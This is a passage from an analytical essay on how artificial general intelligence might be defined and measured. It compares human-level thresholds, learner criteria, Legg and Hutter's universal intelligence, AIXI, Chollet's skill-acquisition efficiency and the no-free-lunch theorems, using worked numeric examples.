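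In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, also deny that human intelligence is general. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history. He is superb compared with other people, but writing a program that plays much better is not particularly difficult. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and fail to notice because they compare themselves with one another. They argue that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people mistake this narrow range of tasks for the full range.

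Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already rejected this argument in a public exchange with LeCun in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, and could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

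That is true, but most possible problems are of no interest to anyone. Yampolskiy himself quotes Chollet's remark that the tasks relevant to our universe are not a random sample of all conceivable tasks. The Carlsen example shows that the human ceiling in chess is low by the standards of computers, but it doesn't show that people can't learn an unfamiliar game. So the objection is more about how well people can learn to do things than about how many different things they can learn.

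Someone who wants human-level machines can accept nearly all of this and give up the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues reply that a field should not misname its goal, because people who think humans are general will try to imitate humans when they could aim for something better. They propose aiming instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. They haven't yet said what makes a task useful.

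Goldfeder and colleagues also favour learning over present skill. They sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and they think learning is easier to measure. Testing for skills requires a growing list of tasks, while the obvious measure of learning is how quickly a system acquires a new skill. A machine could therefore be superhumanly adaptable before it has any skills, but it would have to be able to learn more than any child can. They also expect fast learners to need strong built-in assumptions about the world, so they are not recommending a strict blank slate.

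### Choosing the tasks

*The Relativity of AGI* gives the objection about tasks a mathematical form. It treats AGI as a relation, which it writes as

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B).

A is the system and T is a family of tasks. The distribution μ gives the probability of meeting each task, Π measures performance, and B is a budget that limits resources such as computing power, time and the number of examples. Whether a system counts as an AGI depends on μ, so a claim that it does is incomplete unless μ is specified.

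The first theorem is that the same system can be an AGI under one distribution and not under another. The proof uses one distribution made up entirely of a task the system does well, another made up entirely of a task it does badly, and a pass mark between the two results. This is correct but not very worrying, because nobody proposes to test for AGI with a single task.

A second theorem uses smaller changes. Suppose an AGI must succeed at 95% of tasks, and the office system succeeds at all thousand of its own. If new card games replace 6% of the list, the system drops to 94% and stops being an AGI. The proof doesn't support the paper's conclusion that arbitrarily small changes of this sort can disqualify a system. If card games replaced only 1% of the list, the office system would still succeed at 99%. A change must use up the whole margin between the system's failure rate and the permitted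 one, so a tiny change can disqualify only a system that barely passes.

The theorems show that a definition has to specify its tasks, and defenders of the threshold can do that. *A Definition of AGI* lists abilities, and OpenAI's charter refers to the economy, where wages and the number of workers could be used to weight the tasks. But these economic weights would change over time. If machines make some kind of work very cheap, people may spend a smaller share of their money on it, and the jobs that remain will be the ones machines are bad at. The standard would then become harder to meet as machines approached it. Fixing the list in a particular year would avoid this, but future machines might then be tested on jobs that no longer exist.

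### Knowledge and uneven profiles

Even with an agreed list of tasks, a high score can come from knowledge and preparation instead of intelligence. Chess is the classic example. MIRI quotes a 1958 paper by Newell and colleagues, who thought that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. They allowed that some trick might produce excellent chess in a way unlike a human's, as a wheel does the work of a leg, but they saw no such trick. In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good still expected that a program of grandmaster strength would bring ultra-intelligent machines very close.

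Deep Blue proved them wrong, since it played only chess. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, was similarly limited. Adams and colleagues note that moving it to insurance or call-centre work would have required substantial reprogramming, which they compare to performing brain surgery on a person for each new kind of task. In a chapter for the OECD, Ernest Davis warns, as Wang does, about using human tests on machines, because people developed those tests to distinguish between human beings or to judge whether a person is fit for something.

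*A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-5 a score of 29 out of 30 for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 out of 70 for the other areas. The paper says models benefit in those three areas from vast amounts of training data. It also warns that companies sometimes train their models on material very similar to the tests, and recommends rephrasing the questions or using different ones.

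Broad tests make cheating harder, because nobody can prepare a system for everything. Prior knowledge is a problem only if the test is meant to measure the ability to learn more, as the learner criterion requires. For some purposes, the knowledge itself is what matters. A hospital, for example, wants to hire someone who already knows medicine rather than someone who could have learned it.

A single threshold also fits machines badly because their abilities are uneven. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage. If this pattern continues, a system may be superhuman at most things but remain below the threshold because it is weak in one basic ability. Under Legg's two-stage test, for example, a system that had surpassed every living scientist would not even be a minimal AGI if it failed at one ordinary cognitive task.

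Uneven performance alone doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, since people are uneven too. MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI" made by combining the best specialised programs of the day. It would be terrible at most tasks and superhuman at a few, and MIRI observes that individual humans have somewhat similar profiles. But the Kludge AI couldn't deal with fairly arbitrary problems or apply what it learned in one field to another.

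*A Definition of AGI* gives conflicting advice about how to combine uneven abilities. It adds the ability scores into a total, so strength in one area offsets weakness in another. But it also compares a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest part, and by that reasoning both GPT-4 and GPT-5 should have scored zero. The researchers seem aware of this. They say that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores as well as the total. That is sensible, but it doesn't set a threshold, so anyone who wants a yes or no still has to decide which weaknesses disqualify a system.

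### The case for keeping the threshold

Despite these objections, one practical advantage of the threshold is that it can be tested. MIRI suggests listing economically important jobs and giving machines a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. There is no comparable exam for a machine that has not yet learned anything.

The systems that meet this threshold are also the ones that would change people's lives. A machine that can do most jobs will affect wages, and one that can do what a skilled programmer does could break into computers. An untaught learner can do neither. The threshold also matters for commitments such as OpenAI's charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that shares its values if that project comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be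 "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." If a minimal learner counted as an AGI, a laboratory could trigger this promise with a machine that could not read.

This argument from consequences gives the reason that was missing in the case of the unschooled adult. Employers and governments have practical reasons to care whether a machine has been educated, even if education adds nothing to its general intelligence. The threshold is therefore a good way to judge when machines will have large effects. Whether it is also a good definition of general intelligence depends on how closely general intelligence is connected to those effects.

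Definitions based on human-level performance aren't always both easy to test and tied to economic value, though. *A Definition of AGI* offers a fairly concrete exam, but the researchers say that it doesn't directly predict automation. The charter defines AGI by economic value, but Goldfeder and colleagues consider that definition impossible to assess because testers would have to keep adding benchmarks.

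The consequences can also begin before a system reaches human-level performance. Yampolskiy notes that an AI would be dangerous if it were better than humans in just a few strategic domains. *A Definition of AGI* gives separate names to systems that could create a pandemic or attack critical infrastructure, which it says may arrive before or after AGI. For these dangers, it would be better to test for the particular ability. A learner that is still incompetent can also have consequences if it will soon be able to do a great deal, and a government might reasonably want to know about it before it has finished learning.

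Finally, the threshold is arguably what people meant by AGI. The reader who objected to the term "baby AGI" also wrote that "if your AGI definition includes most humans, it sucks", because most humans can't do the interesting things humanity does. Another participant reasonably replied that the famous warnings were mainly about superintelligence, which already had a name.

### Performance after training

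A compromise would require human-level performance, but only after the system has had the training a human would get. Employers do not expect a new employee to know the job already, and under this criterion the same would hold for machines.

Adams and colleagues quote Nilsson's 2005 proposal as advocating a system with "minimal, although extensive, built-in capabilities", which probably means as few as possible, though still many. These would include the ability to improve through learning "along with many other abilities", so he wasn't thinking of a blank slate. Adams and colleagues also adopt the requirement that an AGI handle new tasks without anyone reprogramming it, though it may change its own structure, even dramatically. This would help ensure that the system gains new abilities through training and not from a programmer.

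Nilsson's employment test, which would replace the Turing test with the jobs people do for a living, also shifted somewhat from requiring actual ability to requiring potential ability. He first required programs to be able to perform the jobs. MIRI points out that later in the same discussion he required only that people be able to automate them, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear, as buggy-whip making did. MIRI prefers this test to the others it considers but calls it a bit unfair, because probably no single human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. It adds that many unusually skilled people might pass nearly all of them if they could spend a lifetime training for each, and that an AGI with a near-perfect memory and no need for sleep should be able to train itself much faster.

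The same issue comes up in a partly fictional dialogue that an AI safety enthusiast posted online. A professor proposes that an AI is certainly an AGI if it can do more than half of all human jobs, since an average human can do an average number of jobs after finite training. The other speaker objects that nobody has ever been able to do half of all jobs, so the test would detect superintelligence rather than human-level intelligence. One commenter was confident of being able to do more than half of them, one at a time, given about three weeks of training and knowledge of the languages involved. Another replied that this is probably true of the jobs held by half of all workers, because so many people are cashiers or work on assembly lines, but not of half the occupations in an official classification.

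Ben Goertzel's "robot college student test", which MIRI also discusses, applies the compromise to education. A robot enrols at a human university, takes classes the same way as the other students, and counts as an AGI if it gets its degree. It can start without knowing the subject, but it must be able to understand the lectures.

That condition matters a great deal for the newborn. Three weeks of training is enough to make someone a cashier only because they have already spent many years learning to talk, count and deal with people. "The training that a human would get" could mean just the job training, or it could also include the whole upbringing before it. The table shows how the two readings differ, assuming the learning system learns as well as a person.

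| System | No further training | Job training only | Upbringing and job training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office system | Passes if the tasks exclude learning | Fails | Fails |
| Learning system, first day | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Learning system, after school | Depends on the tasks | Passes | Passes |

If the allowance covers only job training, a newborn human and the learning system both fail, so the compromise still requires an educated mind. Its threshold is lower than the usual one and excludes the office system. If the allowance also covers an upbringing, most human newborns pass, and so does the learning system before anyone has taught it anything. This second version is close to the learner criterion, with a human standard for efficiency and for the ceiling.

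In the notation of *The Relativity of AGI*, the two versions differ only in the budget B. No fact about intelligence determines how large B should be. A company that wants to use the machine for work next month should choose a small budget, and someone who wants to know whether its designers have solved the problem of general learning should choose a large one.

The compromise also changes the assessment of pretrained models. Pretraining serves as the model's upbringing, and includes far more text than any person could read, so only the job training remains. But to benefit from three weeks of instruction, a trainee has to remember on Friday what the instructor explained on Monday, and GPT-5 scored zero on that ability. A model could still do well in a profession it knows from its training data, but it would have trouble with a job whose rules only the instructor knew.

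With the large budget, the lack of predecessors is a problem only for the first machine of a new design. If that machine learned to perform at a human level, its builders could make another with the same initial state and would have good reason to call the second one an AGI before it had learned anything.

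## How measures of intelligence score a beginner

Someone who calls that second machine an AGI before its first lesson is crediting it for things it will do later. A tester who examined it the same day would give it zero. Researchers have proposed mathematical measures of intelligence that might settle who is right, but a learning system's score depends heavily on when it is tested.

### A hundred tasks and a hundred trials

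Suppose there are 100 tasks, each with a score from 0 to 1. An expert program that never learns scores 0.9 on 40 of them and 0.1 on the other 60. Its average is therefore 0.42, now and forever. A learner practises all 100 tasks in parallel and starts at zero on every one. At trial t its score on each task is

0.8 × (1 − 2^(−t/10)),

which means that every ten trials close half of the remaining gap between its score and 0.8.

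| Trial | Expert | Learner's current score | Learner's average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 11 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 25 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The learner's current skill passes the expert's at about trial 11. Its running average, which includes the bad early scores, doesn't pass the expert's until about trial 25. Its average over all 100 trials is about 0.68. A tester will therefore rate the expert higher after 5 trials but the learner higher after 100, even though nobody has changed either program.

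The example favors the learner by assuming that practice works equally well on every task. The expert still scores higher on its own 40 tasks, 0.9 to the learner's 0.8, so a customer who needs only those tasks has no reason to switch.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, say that whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult depends on the time scale. Dealing with a hard task immediately is a matter of experience. Dealing with it eventually may not take much intelligence either, since a system can succeed by trying a vast number of solutions, as Levin search does. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

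One criticism of ordinary intelligence tests is that they are static, meaning they measure present knowledge and ability, which is unfair to someone like an unschooled adult. In a dynamic test, the tester sets a problem, tells the person how they did, sets another, and watches for improvement. This is expensive with people and open to bias, but a computer can act as the tester when the examinee is a machine.

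A machine on its first day can't follow instructions, so the tester has to guide it with rewards, as an animal trainer does. This makes a low score ambiguous, because the machine may have been unable to solve the problem or may never have worked out what the problem was.

Legg and Hutter's informal definition is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version is

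Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

- Υ(π), or upsilon of pi, is the agent's universal intelligence.
- π is the agent. Only its behaviour matters, meaning how likely it is to take each action after everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, a puzzle or a simulated world, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. (In *The Relativity of AGI*, the same letter stood for a distribution of tasks.) The sum includes every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, provided that it never pays out more than 1 in total.
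- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment over its whole life.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, just as each extra bit halves a program's share of the time in Levin search.

Legg and Hutter limit total reward to 1 because of a problem shown in a made-up example. One agent earns 0.9 in every cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the explorer has averaged only 0.36, and it doesn't catch up until cycle 640.

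The usual solution is to discount later rewards by a fixed percentage, but the choice of percentage can decide which system scores higher. If each trial counts 95% as much as the one before, the learner in the made-up example gets about 0.47 and beats the expert, but at 90% it gets about 0.33 and loses. Legg and Hutter didn't want their definition to depend on such a number, so they let each environment have its own timetable of rewards within the limit.

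In one of their environments, the agent has two possible actions and earns a reward whenever it switches from one to the other. The reward in cycle k is 2^(−k), so it halves every cycle, and an agent that repeats the same action for the first ten cycles before learning to switch misses more than 99% of the available reward. Slow learning can therefore greatly reduce an agent's total reward, even if the agent acts perfectly afterward.

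The learning system's first day needs no special treatment, because π covers what the system would do after every possible history, including one full of lessons. The score already counts whatever the system would learn in each environment, so it doesn't change as the system learns. If someone taught it for ten years and then scored the educated system as a new agent, that agent would have its own score, presumably a higher one wherever the education helped.

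The measure also seems to score learners above specialists. Legg and Hutter describe a very simple learner that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action that has brought the most reward in the same situation, and otherwise it acts at random. They argue that this learner would outscore Deep Blue, which would miss even trivial regularities outside chess. They don't calculate either score, but the argument is plausible because chess is only one environment and has a small weight.

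The abilities that make a child impressive count for much less under these weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A world with a language, a school and a set of accounts to keep would surely need a program far longer than 100 bits. The learning system's progress from illiteracy to bookkeeping would therefore hardly affect its score, which would depend mainly on how fast it learned tiny games like the one with two actions.

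Legg and Hutter admit that they don't know how a human would score. Much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and they wonder whether a person would score very high compared with some machine-learning algorithms. Their measure doesn't use human performance as the standard, but there is no guarantee that a child would do well on it. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) gives complex environments more influence and adapts the test to the examinee's level. That should help, though it would still be hard to build a test that simulates an environment complex enough to include a school.

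### AIXI, the perfect beginner

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that Hutter had defined several years earlier. It starts with no knowledge of any particular domain. It treats every computable environment as possible and gives simpler ones a higher probability, halving the probability for each extra bit in the program that describes the environment. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that AIXI learns by eliminating programs that are inconsistent with what has happened so far. It then calculates the expected future reward of each available action across the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest.

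AIXI gets the highest score because the measure adds up reward across environments with certain weights, and AIXI chooses its actions to maximize that same weighted sum. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. An agent with built-in knowledge of chess could beat AIXI in the first few games, but it would lose whatever it gained there in other environments, so its total could never exceed AIXI's.

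Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, calls AIXI "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". This is strong mathematical support for the learner criterion, since the top score goes to an agent that starts with no specific knowledge of chess, Spanish or any other subject. However, AIXI earns that score because its initial preference for simplicity matches the weights in the measure, not because it lacks knowledge. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that its maximum score assumes that AIXI and the measure share a reference machine, the idealised computer that determines how long each program is. Choosing that machine amounts to choosing a prior, and according to *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* a suitable choice can make any agent optimal.

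Nobody can build AIXI or calculate any agent's exact score. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces the difficulty to the halting problem. Finding the shortest program with a given output requires knowing what all the shorter programs do, but some of them run forever, and no general method can identify which. Hutter's original paper describes a resource-limited version of AIXI, but that version's computing time still grows exponentially.

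Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians have a good definition of randomness, even though no finite set of checks can prove that an infinite sequence is random. For practical testing, they suggest generating many environments at random and replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable substitute that also accounts for a program's running time. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) works toward a practical version of this kind. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) still criticizes the formal definitions for lacking a concrete family of tasks with an explicit notion of difficulty. It proposes a small family in which difficulty depends on how many rules, and which ones, the experimenter holds back during training.

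A computable test would not fix another problem, which is that the measure ignores how much computation the agent uses. Time in the measure advances by one step each time the agent and the environment exchange signals, so an agent can think for 40,000 years between steps without lowering its score. Legg and Hutter object to resource limits in a definition of intelligence. They give the example of a rat as clever as a human, which nobody would call more intelligent for having a smaller brain. They accept that an agent could therefore earn a high score by using an unimaginably large table of precomputed answers.

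That consequence is hard to accept for AGI. A table with the right action for every possible history would score exactly as well as a learner that works the actions out, though someone would have had to supply all the answers. The rat example shows that a smaller brain isn't a sign of greater intelligence, but not that we should ignore how much work a machine's builders did beforehand when we want to know whether it can learn.

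### Chollet's measure

François Chollet's measure takes that preparation into account. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a system turns its priors and experience into skill at tasks that require it to generalise. For a single task, the simplified formula is

score = skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

The full measure averages this over a chosen set of tasks and weights each one by how much people value it.

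Every quantity except skill is a fraction of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the part of that program that the system effectively contains before training. Knowledge unrelated to the task adds almost nothing to them. Experience is the relevant, new information that the system receives in training. Repeating a lesson adds nothing to experience for a fast learner that has already absorbed it, but every repetition that a slow learner needs counts, so experience can exceed 1.

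Generalisation difficulty is the part of the program still missing after combining the initial system with the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly. (The paper's formula measures this missing part, although its wording suggests the part already explained.) If that simplest program also works in the test, the difficulty is zero.

These made-up cases show how the terms interact.

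| System | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner before any lessons | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quick beginner after lessons | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.40 |
| Slow beginner after lessons | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.20 |
| Well-prepared learner after lessons | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Ready-made expert | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

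The quick beginner scores higher than the well-prepared learner, even though it needed more than twice as much experience, because it started with much less of the solution. The slow beginner knew just as little at the start but scores lower than the well-prepared learner, so ignorance alone doesn't produce a high score. The ready-made expert has the most skill but scores zero because its designers left it nothing to work out.

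The beginner without lessons also scores zero if the tester counts only what it has learned so far, because it has no skill to put in the numerator. The full formula covers all the courses of training that would bring the system up to a required level of skill, weighted by their probability. The score is then what one should expect from the system after training, so a good learner has a high score before training begins. A system that would never reach the required level scores zero no matter how long it trains.

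Chollet's formal measure and Legg and Hutter's both give a beginner credit for what it would learn, even before it has learned anything. Under either measure, a tester can find out what it would learn only by teaching it.

Without a required level of skill, a tester might divide the skill gained by the number of trials. In the example with 100 tasks, that ratio falls from about 0.054 at trial 1 to 0.04 at trial 10 and 0.008 at trial 100, so the learner would look less intelligent the longer it studied. Chollet recommends fixing a level of skill and comparing how much experience different systems need to reach it. If that level is 0.6, the learner reaches it at trial 20, and a rival that took 40 similar trials would be half as efficient. If the level were 0.85, the learner would never reach it and would score zero.

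Chollet distinguishes an intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces, a frozen solution to a task. The office system is a collection of skill programs, so he would agree with Xu that the intelligence was in the process that produced it.

Chollet also avoids the trouble with tiny games. He thinks intelligence only makes sense relative to some range of tasks, and that AI researchers should use the human range. People can then give bookkeeping as much weight as they like, but the score depends on their choice, which he acknowledges is subjective.

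Chollet's measure is weakest in its treatment of priors. His formula uses the same sort of program length as Legg and Hutter's, so nobody can compute it exactly, and he concedes that it would be "generally impractical to fully quantify prior knowledge". He therefore recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. This is sensible, but the dispute over minimal learners is largely about systems with very different priors. Comparing a newborn with a pretrained model would require knowing how much of the solution to bookkeeping is already present in the newborn's brain and how much in the model's parameters, and nobody has a good way to measure either.

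It isn't clear what belongs on the list of priors. Chollet would count innate knowledge about the world as a prior, but not innate strategies for learning, which he considers part of the intelligence he wants to measure. He acknowledges that the boundary is partly subjective. The brain mechanisms that help people find their way around, for example, could count as knowledge or as a learning strategy.

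Another gap concerns accumulation, one of the four conditions on the learner. To keep the mathematics simple, Chollet assumes a system starts each new task with only its built-in priors, as if it had forgotten all earlier tasks, though he says the definitions could be extended. *Continual-ARC* (2026) follows systems through 200 rounds of puzzles adapted from ARC, the benchmark Chollet built on his definition. It tests whether systems retain old skills until they need them again and whether those skills help with similar puzzles they have never seen.

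Chollet doesn't claim that his definition of intelligence is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, expresses doubt that efficient learning covers everything people mean by the word, but says it is hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. That seems fair. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical concern that tests based on Chollet's definition could end up measuring aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

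### How old is a machine?

Psychologists once had a much simpler way to avoid penalising beginners. In 1905 Alfred Binet published a test in which children did things like naming parts of the body and counting coins. William Stern later turned the results of such tests into an intelligence quotient:

IQ = mental age ÷ chronological age × 100.

A child's mental age is the age of a typical child who performs equally well. A ten-year-old who performs like a typical twelve-year-old has an IQ of 120. A four-year-old who performs like a typical five-year-old has a higher IQ, 125, though the ten-year-old knows far more. Similarly, *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) observes that people who call children gifted usually mean that they are fast learners rather than "walking encyclopedias".

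The ratio of mental age to actual age never worked for adults. A 40-year-old who did as well as a typical 20-year-old would have an IQ of 50, even if most other 40-year-olds did no better. Legg and Hutter add that psychologists have since discredited the concept of mental age, and that a modern IQ compares people with other people, and children with others of the same age. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argue that a quotient based on such comparisons makes no sense for machines, because machines don't form a species whose members can be compared at the same stage of development.

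One could give a machine a mental age by finding the age at which a typical child does as well, but the machine would also need a chronological age. Suppose it does as well as a typical six-year-old. Its chronological age could be three months if we count running time, 60 years if we count experience at the rate a child gets it, or 600 years if we count energy at the rate a child's brain uses it.

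| Measure of age | The machine's age | Quotient |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 3 months | 2,400 |
| Experience | 60 years | 10 |
| Energy | 600 years | 1 |

The same machine can rate as a prodigy or an extremely slow learner, depending on the measure. Computation would add another row to the comparison, but no one knows how many computing steps a child's brain performs in a year.

Existing measures count different things. Legg and Hutter count exchanges with the environment, and Chollet counts information. He mentions computation, time, energy and risk as alternatives but leaves them out, partly because a system that needs less information often uses less energy and takes fewer risks. *A Matter of Time* (2026) divides the gain in competence by the sum of the data, energy, development and time used. To add these up, someone must first decide how many hours are equivalent to a kilowatt-hour.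 *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes the latest version of Chollet's benchmark, counts the actions a system needs in an environment it has never seen.

A test can run too fast for one system and too slowly for another. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe want their test to work at any speed. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) explains that it begins with very rapid exchanges and slows down if the results are poor. The paper also says that a test able to adapt automatically to every possible physical system is far out of reach.

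For the learner criterion, experience seems the best measure of age. Running time depends heavily on hardware, and faster computers don't improve how a machine learns. But computation can't be unlimited, as Levin search showed, so a reasonable test would measure how much experience a machine needs and set a generous limit on its computing time.

The testers would also have to agree on when a system's life begins. A pretrained model already has a vast amount of experience at release if its life begins with pretraining, but if its life begins at release, it is a beginner that can already pass law exams. Chollet's formula reduces this difficulty because it counts both priors and experience, and moving the starting point from the beginning of pretraining to the end turns experience into priors. But the exchange isn't even, because priors can't exceed 1, while a slow learner's experience can be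 far greater. If a model needed a whole library to learn what a child learns from a few books, starting the count after pretraining would remove most of that inefficiency from the calculation.

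## What a learner must have built in

Chollet's formula divides by priors, so other things being equal, a system scores higher the less it starts with. But a blank slate in the strict sense, the extreme case with no built-in assumptions at all, couldn't learn anything.

A machine without assumptions has no reason to prefer one rule over another when both fit its data equally well. Suppose it records a 1 for each day a lamp is on and a 0 for each day it is off, and after three days the record is 111. The rule "always on" predicts another 1, while the rule "on for three days, then off for one" fits the record equally well and predicts a 0. The next two days could go in four ways, and some rule that fits the record predicts each one. Most people would bet on the lamp staying on because that rule is simpler, but they preferred simple rules before they saw the lamp.

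### No free lunch

The general versions of this result are called no-free-lunch theorems, and David Wolpert published the first ones for machine learning in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with someone predicting each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, using only the results from earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Each method gets all three days right in one history and all three wrong in another, makes one mistake in three histories, and makes two mistakes in the remaining three.

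The table compares two of the methods. Both predict "tasty" on the first day. After that, the copier predicts that today will be like yesterday, and the contrarian predicts the opposite.

| History (T = tasty, N = not) | Copier's mistakes | Contrarian's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |
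| **Total** | **12** | **12** |

Each method gets 12 of its 24 predictions wrong, as does every other method, including one that always predicts "tasty".

These totals count every history equally. The theorem likewise assumes a uniform distribution, in which all possible problems are equally likely, and concludes that all learners then do equally well on cases they haven't seen. That is a strange assumption about the real world. If all eight histories are equally likely, yesterday's oatmeal provides no information about today's, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that assuming a uniform distribution amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that, under this assumption, a sky that has been blue for a thousand years is just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

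*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) offers evidence that real problems aren't like this. Random data almost never have a short description. The chance that some program could shorten a random string by even 20 bits is at most about one in 500,000. Real data are much more regular, and the researchers could compress the correct labels in collections of photographs and in many kinds of tables. They also rearranged tables on, for example, advertising clicks and airline delays into images. Networks designed for photographs still found regularities in these images, although they had no spatial structure. The researchers conclude that a single learner that prefers simple patterns can handle problems from many domains.

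In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues used untrained language models with random parameters to continue sequences of numbers, and found that the models already favoured simple continuations. Such a network has learned nothing about any domain, so it is a blank slate in the loose sense, but it has a preference for simplicity built into its design.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, had already responded to arguments of this general kind. He uses the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing methods, not as a claim that the world is uniform. He adds that showing the world isn't uniform doesn't tell anyone which learner to use, because a learner does well only if its bias matches the problems it is given. This seems right, since the copier would do terribly in a world where tasty and bad oatmeal strictly alternated, even though that world would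 be very regular. Goldblum and colleagues must also claim that real problems tend to be simple in the way their networks prefer, and they support this with experiments, not a proof.

A system that starts with no bias can't learn a good one from experience, and evolution can improve a bias but can't create the first one. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show that the same counting argument applies to both. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed response to each of 19 possible inputs. Every day presents one new input, and only creatures with the correct response survive. If the first generation contains every possible set of responses in equal numbers, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth, because being right about the first three inputs has no bearing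 on the others. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that nature got its initial bias from chemistry, because molecules form simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones.

People who use statistics often supply the bias themselves. They choose a family of possible rules, such as straight lines, and the algorithm finds the one that best fits the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that we should understand many standard methods this way, and that such a method can be good even though it works only as well as the family someone chose for it. This is a good defence of statistics, but it is less useful for AGI, because a machine that needs an engineer to choose a new family of rules for each problem leaves an important part of every problem to the engineer.

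### How an ideal learner can go wrong

A preference for simplicity is a modest assumption, and it is almost the only one that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, makes about its environment. But *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that the choice of language for describing rules is part of the bias, since a programmer can design a language in which a very strange rule has a one-letter name.

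The choice of language doesn't matter much for a system that only makes predictions, because changing it adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent that has to act has no such guarantee. They construct a prior that gives every computable environment some probability, as AIXI's usual prior does, but makes AIXI behave as badly as they like.

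Suppose AIXI can press a left or a right button and gets a reward between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior" gives a very high probability to an environment that works normally as long as the agent presses left. If it ever presses right, it never gets any reward again, which they call going to hell. AIXI also considers environments in which the right button is harmless, or much better. But an agent that keeps pressing left would see the same results in those environments as in the one with hell. Since AIXI won't press the right button to find out, nothing it sees can make hell seem less likely.

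If AIXI assigns a probability of about 91% to pressing right leading to hell, where the reward is always 0, its expected reward for pressing right is at most about 0.09. It will therefore press left as long as it expects a reward above 0.1 for that, even if the right button would always have given a reward of 1. In the same way, Leike and Hutter can make AIXI get only a third of its predictions right in a guessing game where tossing a coin would get half of them right. One version of AIXI is the best possible agent by Legg and Hutter's measure, but another version that assigns different probabilities to the same environments can score close to the minimum.

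Leike and Hutter consider the language behind the dogmatic prior unnatural, and nobody would choose it by accident. But they report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural language for this purpose. A designer can partly solve the problem by also building in a tendency to explore more than the agent's prior recommends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions one such method, Thompson sampling, in which the agent occasionally picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. However, an agent that explores thoroughly enough will do things that it has good reason to think are dangerous.

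### What infants start with

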